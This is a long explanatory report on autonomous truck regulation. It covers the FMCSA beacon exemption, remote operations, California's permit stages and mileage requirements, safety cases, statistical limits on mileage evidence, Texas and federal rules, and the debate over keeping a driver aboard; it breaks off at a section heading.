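The legal test is whether the exemption would probably be at least as safe as the existing rule. Aurora's evidence included its record under the first waiver, from October 2025 to January 2026. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption From Aurora* (2026), 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles in that period and used their beacons for nearly 10 hours in total. Aurora reported no faults or power problems, and no collisions while a truck was stopped with its beacons on.

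Only 10 hours of the half-million-mile record tested the beacons. Even if other vehicles hit trucks with working beacons once every 3.3 hours on average, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no crash in 10 hours. The record is useful evidence that the beacons switch on and stay on, but very weak evidence about whether they prevent crashes.

The other evidence was two studies from 2022, one by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute with funding from Waymo and one by Aurora. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026) reports that FMCSA reviewed research comparing beacons with triangles and found that drivers began to brake or change lanes further from the stopped truck when they saw beacons. At night, the beacons also led drivers to brake earlier and pass more slowly.

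Some of the evidence favoured triangles over beacons. In a letter granting Aurora an earlier waiver, FMCSA (2026) noted that fewer drivers responded to beacons than to triangles in five of the eight scenarios in Aurora's own study. Both findings can be true. Suppose 60 out of 100 drivers react to triangles, at an average of 150 metres, and 50 react to beacons, at an average of 200 metres. Beacons would give more room to the drivers who react, but more drivers would fail to react. It is hard to say which effect matters more for safety, since some drivers who did not react may already have been in a lane well clear of the truck.

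Both studies were complete before FMCSA's 2024 refusal, so they can't by themselves explain why the agency changed its decision. The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with flashing* (2026) reports that FMCSA relied on operating experience and additional safeguards.

### The conditions

The flashing amber beacons must be visible from the front and rear. They must come on as soon as possible, and within 5 minutes of a qualifying stop, whereas a human driver has 10 minutes to put out triangles. The ordinary hazard lights must stay on too. The beacons need a redundant power source, because an electrical fault could otherwise both stop the truck and switch off its warning lights.

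Five minutes is still a long time to allow for an automatic light to turn on. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the nearest lane, about 83 would pass before the beacons had to be on. The wording "as soon as possible" should make a delay that long rare.

Operators must report within five calendar days any crash that happens while the beacons are on or should have been on. They must also file annual reports on failures. These reports should soon be more informative than the original evidence. If Aurora's fleet grows to 1,000 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year and stopping as often as in the first waiver period, its beacons would be on for about 2,000 hours a year.

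The exemption applies only to certain Level 4 trucks and operations, within the trucks' operating conditions. Aurora had asked to pull double and triple trailers and to operate tank vehicles, which its temporary waivers excluded. It did not ask to carry loads that would require a human driver to hold a hazardous-materials endorsement.

### Objections from drivers and safety groups

FMCSA received more than 400 comments on the application. The strongest opposition came from road-safety groups and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents US truckers. OOIDA argued in its comments that the study sites didn't cover the range of weather, lighting, traffic and roads that trucks encounter, according to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026).

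This objection is most convincing on bends and hills. A driver can place a triangle far enough back that approaching traffic sees it before the truck comes into view, but a hill or rock face can hide a beacon mounted on the truck, however bright it is. Michael Eaton made the same point in his comment on the application, writing that the main purpose of triangles is "advance warning distance", not just visibility. Aurora could reduce the problem by programming its trucks to avoid stopping near bends when possible, but the worst faults may force a truck to stop there anyway.

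OOIDA also asked what would happen if the truck overturned or its lights failed. FMCSA conceded that a beacon might not work as expected on a truck lying on its side, but replied that triangles can fall over too, and that drivers may put them in the wrong place or be too badly hurt to put them out. The agency said it had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often than triangles in such cases. This is a weak defence because the law requires that the exemption is likely to be at least as safe as following the rule, and a lack of data on rare failures doesn't show that.

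The Truck Safety Coalition, a group that campaigns against truck crashes, called the exemption "regulatory malpractice", according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. FreightWaves' *Safety groups oppose roadside warning exemption for driverless trucks* reported that the coalition had opposed the first application in 2023, partly because the companies hadn't revealed how often their trucks needed to put out warnings. Aurora's later figure of nearly 10 hours answers part of that complaint, but FMCSA's notice doesn't give the number of stops.

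Supporters reasonably argue that a beacon removes the risk of walking along the edge of a highway to put out triangles. The Truckload Carriers Association, a trade group, welcomed the exemption for this reason. A beacon can also come on within seconds, while a driver may need several minutes to find the triangles and walk back with them. FMCSA suggested that it could consider beacons for trucks with human drivers in future rules. Those trucks could use both, with the beacon warning traffic until the triangles are out, but a driverless truck has only the beacon and its hazard lights.

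Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by cargo van in parts of Texas and Oklahoma where Aurora operates, challenged the earlier waivers in court in September 2026. He argued that the beacons exposed him, in a much lighter vehicle, to danger from stopped heavy trucks. FMCSA replied that the harm he claimed was too speculative to give him the right to sue.

On 5 October, the court refused to suspend the waiver. Giannoulias asked it to reconsider the same day, alleging that an Aurora employee had supplied new internal evidence about the company's operations. Aurora asked the court to seal the material as proprietary.

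### Remote assistance and remote driving

The beacons warn traffic while the truck is stopped. If it stopped because its driving system is uncertain about something, a remote assistant can view the truck's camera feeds and advise the system. The system checks the advice against its own sensor data before driving on.

The truck needs this final check because the scene can change while the assistant is looking at it. If the assistant approves a path and a pedestrian steps into it 5 seconds later, the truck has to stop regardless of the advice. The check may also miss some of the assistant's mistakes. For example, if an assistant wrongly confirms that a traffic light is green, the truck may have no better information to contradict it.

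A remote driver needs a much faster connection. Capturing, compressing and sending video takes time, so the driver reacts to a picture that is already out of date, and the steering or braking command then takes time to travel back. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, the vehicle travels about 2 metres at 25 km/h, or about 8 metres at 100 km/h, before a command can take effect.

The table adds this distance to an ordinary stop, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 4 m/s².

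| Speed | Stopping distance with the driver in the cab | Stopping distance with a 0.3-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 13 metres | 15 metres |
| 100 km/h | 124 metres | 133 metres |

The delay also impairs steering. If a truck at 100 km/h drifts 2 degrees off its lane's direction, it moves sideways by about 29 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. A truck 2.6 metres wide in a 3.7-metre lane has 55 centimetres on each side, so the delay uses up more than half the margin. At 25 km/h, the same drift moves the vehicle only about 7 centimetres.

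Drivers can partly adapt to a constant delay by steering earlier, but a changing delay is harder to anticipate. The connection can also fail completely. In 2 seconds without a signal, a vehicle travels 14 metres at 25 km/h and 56 metres at 100 km/h. It must therefore be able to stop by itself, even if a human normally does all the driving.

A remote assistant avoids most of these problems because the system continues to do the driving. If the assistant takes an extra second to answer, the truck waits a second longer, which is dangerous mainly when it has stopped somewhere unsafe.

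Remote workers cannot fix mechanical faults such as a flat tyre, so the operator has to send a technician or a tow truck, and the vehicle may spend an hour or more beside the road.

### Colruyt's grocery pilot in Leuven

A Belgian delivery trial shows the difference between "unmanned" and "autonomous". Shortly before the launch, *Colruyt is rolling out a driverless delivery vehicle in Leuven* (Neerman, 2026) reported that Collect&Go, the online grocery service of the retailer Colruyt Group, planned to use an electric vehicle with nobody aboard in Leuven from mid-May through August 2026.

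The vehicle carries groceries for two customers at a time and travels at up to 25 km/h. It serves addresses inside the city's ring road but doesn't use the ring road or enter the pedestrian zone. Customers open a compartment with a personal code to get their groceries. The vehicle then returns to the Collect&Go site in Kessel-Lo for the next load.

An operator in Kessel-Lo drives the vehicle remotely by watching its camera images. Managing director Tom De Prater said that the vehicle was technically able to drive itself but that its permit did not allow it. The pilot therefore tests remote driving and whether customers are willing to collect their groceries from the vehicle, but not whether the automation can handle Leuven's streets.

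The low speed makes this a sensible place to try remote driving. The vehicle travels about 2 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds, and it can stop within a short distance if the connection fails. But cyclists and pedestrians can be closer than that, so the speed limit doesn't remove the risk.

The pilot saves little labour while each vehicle needs its own operator. Customers pay 7 euros per delivery, the same as for Collect&Go's existing home delivery by private drivers. If a round trip took 40 minutes, an operator would complete three trips in two hours and bring in 42 euros in fees, or 21 euros an hour. That money would have to cover the operator's wages and help pay for the vehicle. The operator could bring in somewhat more by switching to a second vehicle while a customer unloaded the first.

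Colruyt hopes that one person might eventually manage several vehicles, which would change the economics. This would require the vehicles to do most of their own driving. Colruyt does not appear to have published results from the pilot, such as the number of deliveries, lost connections or emergency stops.

### What California and Germany require of remote staff

California's earlier rules for driverless testing used a single term, "remote operator", for a licensed person who engaged and monitored the vehicle from outside the driver's seat. The California DMV now defines remote drivers and remote assistants separately, and uses the broader term "remote operations support" to cover both jobs as well as customer support and dispatching.

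A company that wants to test or deploy driverless vehicles must describe its remote operations in its safety case. It must explain what triggers a request for help, how quickly remote staff respond, what they can see, how that information helps them understand the situation, and how the company trains them.

The company must report the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the remote assistant, and describe how it tested that its operations remain robust despite these delays. The maximum matters because a rare but dangerously long delay may barely raise the average. If 99 messages take 0.1 seconds and one takes 5 seconds, the average is only about 0.15 seconds.

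These safety-case provisions don't set a maximum delay or a maximum number of vehicles per person. This allows for the difference between a 25 km/h pod and a highway truck, but the DMV has to judge whether each company's figures are good enough.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving created the role of "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off an autonomous vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must respond to its requests for a decision, assess signals about its technical condition, and switch it off when necessary. If the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition with people aboard, the supervisor must contact them immediately.

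German law also requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger someone, the vehicle must refuse it and move to a minimal risk condition. It must also move to a minimal risk condition if the radio link to the supervisor fails. The vehicle must therefore be able to stay safe without the supervisor, even though the supervisor can help it continue.

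Germany's 2022 implementing rules originally required technical supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification. Such training helps supervisors interpret a fault but is probably less useful for deciding whether a van can pass a parked lorry. A separate German ordinance, in force since December 2025, covers remote driving.

### How many vehicles one person can oversee

A remote driver can drive only one vehicle at a time. If each vehicle needs remote driving for 10 minutes of every hour, one person could in theory serve six, but only if no two needed it at the same time. A remote assistant can serve many more, because each vehicle needs help only occasionally.

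If a vehicle needs remote help once every 4 hours and each request takes 3 minutes to resolve, it uses 45 seconds of an assistant's time per hour. Eighty such vehicles would keep one assistant busy all the time, but that ratio would be unworkable because requests arrive at random and a queue would build up.

A standard queueing model gives the average wait. If an assistant is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time and requests take *s* minutes on average, each vehicle waits

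*W* = *ρs* / (1 − *ρ*)

The model assumes that requests arrive independently and vary in length, with many short ones and a few long ones.

| Vehicles for one assistant | Share of time busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 percent | 3 minutes |
| 64 | 80 percent | 12 minutes |
| 72 | 90 percent | 27 minutes |

Adding eight vehicles to a group of 64 more than doubles the wait for remote help. A company could therefore appear to have spare capacity when its vehicles are already waiting too long.

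Larger teams respond much faster at the same ratio of vehicles to assistants. If ten assistants share 640 vehicles, each is still busy 80 percent of the time, but the average wait falls from 12 minutes to about 37 seconds because any free assistant can take the next request. The ratio therefore means little without the team size and waiting time. Even 37 seconds is a long wait for a truck stopped in a live lane, so operators should answer the most dangerous stops first.

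The calculation changes if assistants must also look for problems the vehicles haven't reported. A person watching ten screens would have the same difficulty staying attentive as the safety driver in Tempe, who stopped watching one car that rarely failed. Assistants who only answer requests avoid this problem, but the vehicle has to detect when it needs help.

The queueing model also fails when one event affects many vehicles. If 200 of the 640 vehicles need help at once because of a storm, ten assistants who take 3 minutes per request would need an hour to clear the queue. Vehicles waiting in traffic might then block the technicians and emergency services trying to reach them.

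Something similar happened to Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said its cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request for confirmation. So many requests came in at once that the answers were delayed, and some cars stood at junctions, blocking traffic.

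Hiring enough remote assistants for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, and most of them would usually be idle. Reducing the number of requests for help is better. A company can program vehicles to handle a dead traffic light without confirmation, send one answer to every vehicle facing the same closed road, or stop dispatching vehicles before a storm. California's rules also let officials send emergency geofencing messages that direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area.

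Extra staff would not help if the mobile network failed, because every vehicle in the area would lose contact at once. Each would have to find a safe place to stop without remote help, and several trucks might not fit on the same shoulder.

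## Permits, mileage and safety evidence before the driver is removed

Before a company removes the driver from the cab, someone has to decide that the software, backup equipment and remote staff can replace them. In Texas the company largely makes that decision itself, while in California the DMV makes it under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, which set out the stages, test miles and evidence in unusual detail. Until then, California banned autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads, so developers of box trucks and tractor-trailers couldn't test there even with a safety driver.

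### California's three stages

A company first gets a permit to test with a safety driver, then a permit to test without one, and finally a deployment permit, which allows commercial operation. For the first permit, it must have already tested the vehicle off public roads, in conditions as close as practicable to those the vehicle will meet. It must also show that it can pay up to $5 million in damages. It needs public-road miles only when it applies to move to the next stage.

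| To move to | Low-speed pod | Van under 10,001 pounds | Heavier truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 10,000 miles with a safety driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Driverless deployment | 10,000 more miles, driverless | 50,000 more miles, driverless | 500,000 more miles, driverless |
| Total | 20,000 miles | 100,000 miles | 1,000,000 miles |

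Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles in each of two phases, or 1 million miles in total, before the third phase, which is commercial operation. Some summaries of these figures are confusing. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives 500,000 miles "at each phase" for heavy trucks, and Mishra (2026) used similar words for Reuters, which could be read as 500,000 miles in all three phases. Cannon (2026), in *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, correctly gives the total of 1 million miles, but mentions only one allowance of 400,000 miles in other states and one minimum of 100,000 in California, which together make up half the total.

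The adopted text is clumsily worded, but at each testing stage it appears to require a truck developer to drive at least 100,000 miles in California and to allow up to 400,000 miles elsewhere. The law firm Covington also puts the California minimum at 200,000 miles in total. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* described the same split in the draft rules.

To count miles from another state, the company must give the DMV the same records of system failures, crashes and hard braking that it would have to provide for California, and the operating conditions must be the same or comparable. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes comparable conditions as having similar road types, speeds, lane use, climate, signs and markings. Miles on a flat Texas interstate might therefore count towards a permit for the Central Valley, but they would be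 poor preparation for the long mountain descents north of Los Angeles. Van developers cannot count miles from other states, although they need far fewer miles.

The distances are not very demanding for a well-funded company. Ten trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would cover 500,000 miles in six months. Ten vans each driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 50 days.

In California, a Level 3 van, which always needs a driver, can go straight from testing with a safety driver to deployment after 50,000 miles. The paragraph on heavy vehicles requires 500,000 driverless miles before any deployment, but only Level 4 and 5 systems can get a permit for driverless testing. Read literally, the rules leave no way to deploy a Level 3 truck, even though a person would be in the cab to take over.

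To get a deployment permit, a company must complete the required miles and also satisfy the DMV, through its testing, that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of a crash, injury or death. Covington points out that the rules don't define the term, which gives the agency considerable discretion. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the same record shows an acceptable risk.

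If a deployed vehicle causes concern, the DMV can also require the company to put a test driver or support worker back on board, reduce the fleet, or restrict the hours, roads or weather in which it operates. The agency can take these steps instead of suspending the whole permit, and it can act immediately when it finds an imminent hazard.

### Where a driverless truck may go

The California DMV limits driverless heavy trucks, even those with a permit, to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. They may use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between non-residential sites. The agency kept this restriction because residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres are complex.

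The weight limit matters for parcel delivery because many of couriers' larger step vans weigh more than 10,001 pounds when fully loaded. A driverless van of that size could carry parcels from a sorting centre to a shop, but couldn't go from house to house on 25 mph streets. Lighter vans don't face this restriction, so the rules could encourage companies to automate home delivery with smaller vehicles.

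California also bars autonomous vehicles from carrying hazardous materials that require warning placards, bulk liquids that require a tank endorsement, or oversize loads. Household movers may not use these vehicles.

### Changes that need new approval

A permit covers the operation the company described in its application. If a company wants to change any of the following, it has to apply again:

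- the SAE level
- the type of road
- the maximum speed, if it rises by more than 15 mph
- the geographic area
- the days or hours of operation
- a restriction on the permit, such as a ban on driving in rain
- the make or model of vehicle, if it adds a new one

Each application requires an up-to-date safety case and additional test miles: 10,000 for a pod, 25,000 for a van and 250,000 for a heavy truck. At least 50,000 of the truck miles must be in California. To expand driverless testing, a company must drive the additional miles with a safety driver, even if its trucks already run without one elsewhere. To expand a deployment permit, it can generally drive them with or without a safety driver.

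The requirement doesn't always match the risk. A company whose driverless box trucks supply shops from Monday to Friday would need 250,000 miles of testing to add Saturdays, because that changes the days of operation. The testing would take ten trucks about three months. If the same company replaced the software that recognises pedestrians but kept the same roads, speeds and hours, nothing on the list would require it to apply again.

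The California DMV had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change, but dropped this after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. The agency can still ask for the safety case at any time, but it has to know there is a reason to ask. A short notice of major software releases, with the results of the tests run before them, would close much of this gap without requiring hundreds of thousands of test miles.

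### How a safety case works

A safety case connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. The top claim is usually broad, for example that a truck does not pose an unreasonable risk on a certain highway. The company divides this claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. The company also has to state its assumptions, so that a reviewer can see what would make the argument fail.

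For example, suppose a company claims that its truck will stop for a person standing in its lane at night, beside a broken-down car. At 65 mph, a truck that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 120 metres to stop. The company could divide the claim as follows:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a person in dark clothing at 150 metres | Night tests on a track with dummies | The person is crouching or partly hidden by the car |
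| The software decides to brake within half a second | Timed tests and replays of recorded drives | The computer slows down when the scene is crowded |
| The loaded truck brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road | Brake tests at full weight, and maintenance records | Worn tyres or brakes |
| The truck slows down or stops if fog shortens the detection range | Tests in artificial fog, and data from foggy drives | Patchy fog that begins just beyond a bend |

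The first claim leaves a margin of 30 metres. If the sensors detect the dummy at 150 metres in all 300 track trials, the company can be fairly confident that they would miss it in at most 1 percent of similar trials. This evidence is useful only if people on real highways are similar to the dummy. A good reviewer would probably spend more time on that assumption than on the number of trials.

Writing down each safety claim and the evidence for it can reveal gaps before a crash does. Uber's software in Tempe did not allow for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. If Uber had been required to claim in writing that the car would stop for one, its engineers would have needed a test to support the claim, and the car would probably have failed it.

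A company can produce a biased safety case because it writes the argument and chooses the tests while also wanting the permit. It may collect evidence that supports its claim and give less thought to what could disprove it. A long document can look thorough and still omit a hazard that later kills someone. A safety case is therefore much more convincing when people outside the project have tried to find faults in it.

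### The 14 areas in California's rules

The California DMV requires a description of the safety case with every application, including the initial one for testing with a safety driver. The description must cover evidence of functional safety, "safety of the intended function", the safety of artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety concerns faults, such as a broken sensor. Safety of the intended function concerns hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as with how Uber's system handled pedestrians.

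The description must also address 14 areas, four of which apply only once the company wants to remove the driver.

| Area | What the company describes | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | What the vehicle is for, and its likely hazards | All stages |
| Operating conditions | Where and when it can drive | Driverless testing and deployment |
| System design | How the main parts work together | All stages |
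| Vehicle integration | How the equipment affects the original vehicle's safety features | All stages |
| Verification and validation | How tests cover known and unknown hazards | All stages |
| Human interaction | How the system communicates with people | All stages |
| Safety management | How the company finds and manages risks | All stages |
| Fleet operations | Inspection, maintenance and return to service | All stages |
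| Remote operations | How remote staff help, and with what delay | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Incident response | How the company investigates and corrects problems | All stages |
| After a crash | How it helps those involved and preserves data | All stages |
| First responders | How police and firefighters deal with the vehicle | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Cybersecurity | How it manages attacks that could affect safety | All stages |
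| Misuse | How it prevents and responds to misuse | Driverless testing and deployment |

Several of these areas concern the company more than the vehicle. A truck with excellent software can still be dangerous if nobody replaces a cracked sensor or follows up a near miss. The NTSB found, for example, that poor oversight of Uber's safety drivers contributed to the crash.

If an area doesn't apply, the company has to explain why. It must also explain which standards and methods it used for the safety case. The DMV doesn't prescribe one engineering standard because it found that no single standard covers automated driving.

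### How UL 4600 compares

The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, a voluntary standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020. It lets the company choose its tests, as California's rules do, but it does not share their minimum mileage requirement. It lists many hazards and topics that the safety case must consider, from sensor faults to maintenance mistakes, and requires an independent assessment of the safety case. The company must also choose measurements that would show whether a claim in the safety case is false once the vehicles are in service.

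Under UL 4600, a company should track in service whether the assumptions in its safety case hold. For example, a safety case might assume that a truck's software brakes unnecessarily no more than once every 20,000 miles. If the trucks start doing it every 5,000 miles, the company needs to revise the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

According to Covington, some commenters objected that California's requirement was broader than the usual industry definition of a safety case, such as the one in UL 4600. The DMV rejected the objection. However, companies don't have to submit all their evidence, only a description of the safety case and an explanation of how the evidence supports it. The DMV reasoned that the full evidence can be highly technical and voluminous.

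The DMV may, but need not, consult outside experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential. A UL 4600 assessor would normally expect to see the underlying evidence but has no power to keep a truck off public roads, which the DMV can do by refusing the permit. The two would work well together if the DMV routinely asked for the independent assessor's report, including the objections the company had to answer.

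### What 500,000 clean miles prove

Mileage looks like the most objective requirement in California's rules, but it is weak evidence about serious crashes. Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is

*P* = e^(−*rn*)

This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a crash, the 95 percent upper bound on its crash rate is therefore about

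*r* = 3 / *n*

If a truck drives 500,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is 6 per million miles, or one every 167,000 miles. For a van with 50,000 crash-free miles, the bound is one crash every 16,700 miles, and for a pod with 10,000, it is one every 3,300 miles. The true rates may be much lower, but this mileage alone is not enough to establish that. A single crash in the truck's 500,000 miles would raise its upper bound to about 9.5 per million.

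Federal statistics from the early 2020s allow a rough comparison with ordinary US trucks. The table also shows the chance that a fleet with ordinary human drivers would complete 500,000 miles without each kind of crash.

| Kind of crash | Trucks involved per 100 million miles | Chance of none in 500,000 miles | Clean miles needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash reported to police | About 160 | 45 percent | 1.9 million |
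| Crash with an injury | About 35 | 84 percent | 8.6 million |
| Fatal crash | About 1.7 | 99 percent | 176 million |

An ordinary fleet would almost always complete 500,000 miles without a fatal crash, but so would a much more dangerous one. A fleet with ten times the usual rate of fatal crashes would have a 92 percent chance of doing so, and one with a hundred times the usual rate would still have a 43 percent chance.

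To show that its rate of fatal crashes is below 1 per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take three years to cover that distance. Aurora's 34 trucks would take more than a century at their pace under the first beacon waiver.

Even these figures overstate how much the test can show. National rates include city streets and rural roads. Driverless trucks mainly use interstates, where fatal crashes are less frequent per mile, so they should be compared with a lower rate. The calculation also assumes that the truck stays the same. If engineers rewrite important software after 400,000 miles, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the new version.

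Only the driverless miles show how the truck performs without a safety driver. Adding them to the miles driven with a safety driver to claim a million incident-free miles would be misleading, even if the software was the same in both stages.

### Why require the miles at all

Mileage is more useful for learning about frequent events than rare ones. If a truck has a system failure every 10,000 miles on average, 500,000 miles will produce about 50 failures. That is enough to estimate the failure rate to within roughly 30 percent and to see whether it is improving. A fall from 40 failures in the first half of the test to 10 in the second would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

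Long tests also expose problems that a simulator may leave out because nobody thought to include them. Sensors get dirty, cables work loose and construction crews put cones in odd places. Meanwhile, the company has to maintain the trucks, answer remote requests and deal with police. If ten trucks break down constantly during a six-month test, the developer is not ready to operate a hundred without drivers.

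Mileage is a reasonable check on a system's maturity, but it does not prove safety. It would be a better check if California specified how the miles should be distributed. Heavy trucks must be tested throughout their operating conditions, but there is no minimum mileage for each condition. If 1 percent of a truck's 500,000 test miles are in rain, it has driven only 5,000 miles in rain, and perhaps only a few hundred in rain at night.

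The driverless testing stage also limits how much harm a mistaken approval can do. Suppose the DMV unknowingly approves a truck that is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to be in a fatal crash. Over 500,000 driverless miles, the chance of a fatal crash would be about 8 percent. If 1,000 such trucks went straight into service, they would be in about 17 fatal crashes a year. Starting with a small fleet can't prove the trucks are safe, but it allows time for more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking and minor collisions, to appear before the fleet is large.

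### The Texas approach

Texas has no comparable sequence of stages. For years, a company could operate driverless vehicles there without a special permit if the vehicles were insured, recorded crash data, met federal vehicle standards and could obey traffic law. The legislature tightened these rules in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807, and since May 2026 companies have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to operate commercially without a human driver.

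To get an authorisation in Texas, a company must certify that its vehicles meet the earlier conditions and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. It must also provide a plan for police and firefighters. Texas does not require a minimum number of test miles or a safety case like California's. The state can restrict, suspend or cancel an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

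The main difference is that California examines the evidence before the driver leaves the cab, while Texas mostly relies on the company's word and intervenes if something goes wrong. A company in Texas still has good reasons to be careful, since a serious crash could lead to lawsuits, a federal recall and the loss of its authorisation. But those reasons are weaker for a company that is running out of money and needs to show investors that its vehicles can operate without a driver.

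In Texas's defense, even the test miles California requires would not detect a truck with ten times the normal rate of fatal crashes. Texas's approach also let companies gain experience that California is now willing to count. California's advantage is its safety case and reporting requirements, which make a company explain its reasoning to a regulator that can refuse a permit. If Texas adopted one part of California's system, an outside review of the safety case would probably improve safety more than a mileage quota.

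### Federal rules and bills

No federal rule requires a company to pass through stages before it removes the driver from a truck. Since 2018, the US Department of Transportation has held that its trucking rules need not assume a human driver is on board. In 2019 and again in 2023, FMCSA asked for comments on how to adapt those rules to automated trucks. Meanwhile, it has dealt with some conflicts between the rules and driverless operation one at a time. It granted Aurora a temporary waiver from the warning-triangle requirement in October 2025 and a wider five-year exemption in October 2026.

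Cannon reported in May that the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles and strengthen NHTSA's authority. The bill had gone to a House subcommittee in February. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would create a federal framework for Level 4 and 5 trucks to travel between states with nobody aboard.

A national rule would matter most at state borders. A truck authorised in Texas could drive itself across New Mexico and Arizona, but would need a California permit to continue to Los Angeles. Without that permit, the company would have to put a driver aboard near the border. A single federal standard would remove the need for that handover, but if it replaced California's rules with weaker ones, the country would lose its most detailed review.

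Parts of California's rules may already conflict with federal law. States can generally regulate drivers and vehicle use, but NHTSA sets the standards for vehicle design. Covington suggests that California's requirements for a two-way voice device and an indicator that shows when the system is engaged could infringe on NHTSA's authority. A court could strike down these two requirements and leave the mileage and safety-case requirements in place.

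### Bills to keep a person aboard

California's legislature has tried several times to require a human in heavy autonomous trucks. In 2023 it passed Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a trained operator aboard vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more until the DMV had reported on several years of testing and the legislature had reviewed the results. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the DMV already had the authority it needed. He vetoed a similar bill in September 2024, arguing, according to Trucking Dive, that it would effectively prohibit autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds.

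Assembly Bill 33, introduced for the following session, would prohibit autonomous vehicles from delivering commercial goods to homes or businesses without a human safety operator. Because it would cover small delivery vans and pods as well as heavy trucks, it could affect home delivery more than either of the vetoed bills.

In 2025, Nevada's legislature passed Senate Bill 395, which would have required a person aboard autonomous trucks over about 26,000 pounds, but Governor Joe Lombardo vetoed it.

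The Teamsters, the union that represents many US truck and delivery drivers, have campaigned for these bills, citing safety and jobs. On safety, they argue that a loaded truck can do enormous damage and that a person can deal with situations the engineers didn't foresee. A driver can also notice smoke from a trailer brake, put out triangles and help after a crash. The mileage evidence strengthens this argument, because no company can yet show from road experience alone that its trucks cause fewer deaths.

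The weakness of the argument for requiring an operator is that it depends on the operator paying attention, and the safety driver in Tempe did not. A law that required an operator but not breaks, cameras or shift limits might protect people much less than it seems to. It would still put somebody at the scene of a breakdown, but that is a smaller benefit than preventing a crash.

About 2 million people in the United States drive heavy trucks, and the purpose of the technology is to remove drivers. Developers often say that automated trucks will cover the long highway stretches and leave local driving to people, who can then sleep at home. That may be true for some drivers, but a local job may pay less or be in another city, and the companies don't promise one to every driver they replace. Most drivers are unlikely to lose their jobs soon, because driverless fleets will be small compared with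 the national workforce for the next few years.

An operator requirement would remove most of the industry's financial benefit from automation. Drivers' pay and benefits make up roughly 40 percent of the cost of running a US truck. Because supervising counts as driving under federal hours rules, a truck with one operator would also have to stop after 11 hours, while a truck with no one aboard could continue. This supports Newsom's view that the requirement would work like a ban, even though companies could legally test and operate trucks with someone aboard.

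Companies welcomed the DMV's rules. Daniel Goff of Kodiak told Cannon that the rules allow innovation while keeping strong state oversight. Earl Adams Jr., a former FMCSA chief counsel now at PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, said that autonomous trucks would make freight more efficient, resilient and safe. In these statements, neither man addressed what should happen to the drivers.

It would be better to base the decision to remove the operator on safety evidence. The 2023 bill partly did this by requiring a DMV report before the legislature decided whether to allow the removal. The DMV's rules also depend on evidence, but they let the agency decide, one company at a time. The unions and the industry therefore disagree partly about who should make the decision. The DMV's approval test covers only safety, while a legislature can also consider jobs.

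### The Teamsters' challenge to the rules

After the DMV adopted the rules, the California Teamsters vowed to challenge them in court, according to Covington. Some state and federal politicians also promised to overturn them or make them ineffective.

Under California law, a court can strike down a regulation that conflicts with the statute behind it, isn't reasonably necessary to carry out that statute, or was adopted by an improper procedure. The court would not usually decide whether driverless trucks are a good idea. The DMV can point to a 2012 law that directs it to regulate autonomous vehicles, and to a year of public comment in which it revised the text twice. The union can't rely on a state law requiring a human operator, because Newsom vetoed both bills that would have imposed that requirement.

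The Teamsters might do better to challenge particular decisions. They could argue, for instance, that the DMV has not justified 500,000 miles as a test of safety, since driving that distance can't show whether a truck is far more likely than an ordinary one to kill someone. The DMV could answer that it never relied on mileage alone. The outcome would then depend on how carefully the agency reviews safety cases, which it can't demonstrate until companies start to apply.

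## How highway freight trucks moved from supervised to driverless runs

Aurora, Kodiak AI and PlusAI are developing Level 4 systems and haul paying customers' freight on Texas highways. By December 2026, only Aurora had run highway trucks with nobody in the driver's seat. Kodiak had run trucks with nobody in the cab on private roads in the West Texas oilfields but kept safety drivers on the highway. PlusAI still had a safety driver on its Texas freight runs.

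### Aurora's launch and the return of the observer

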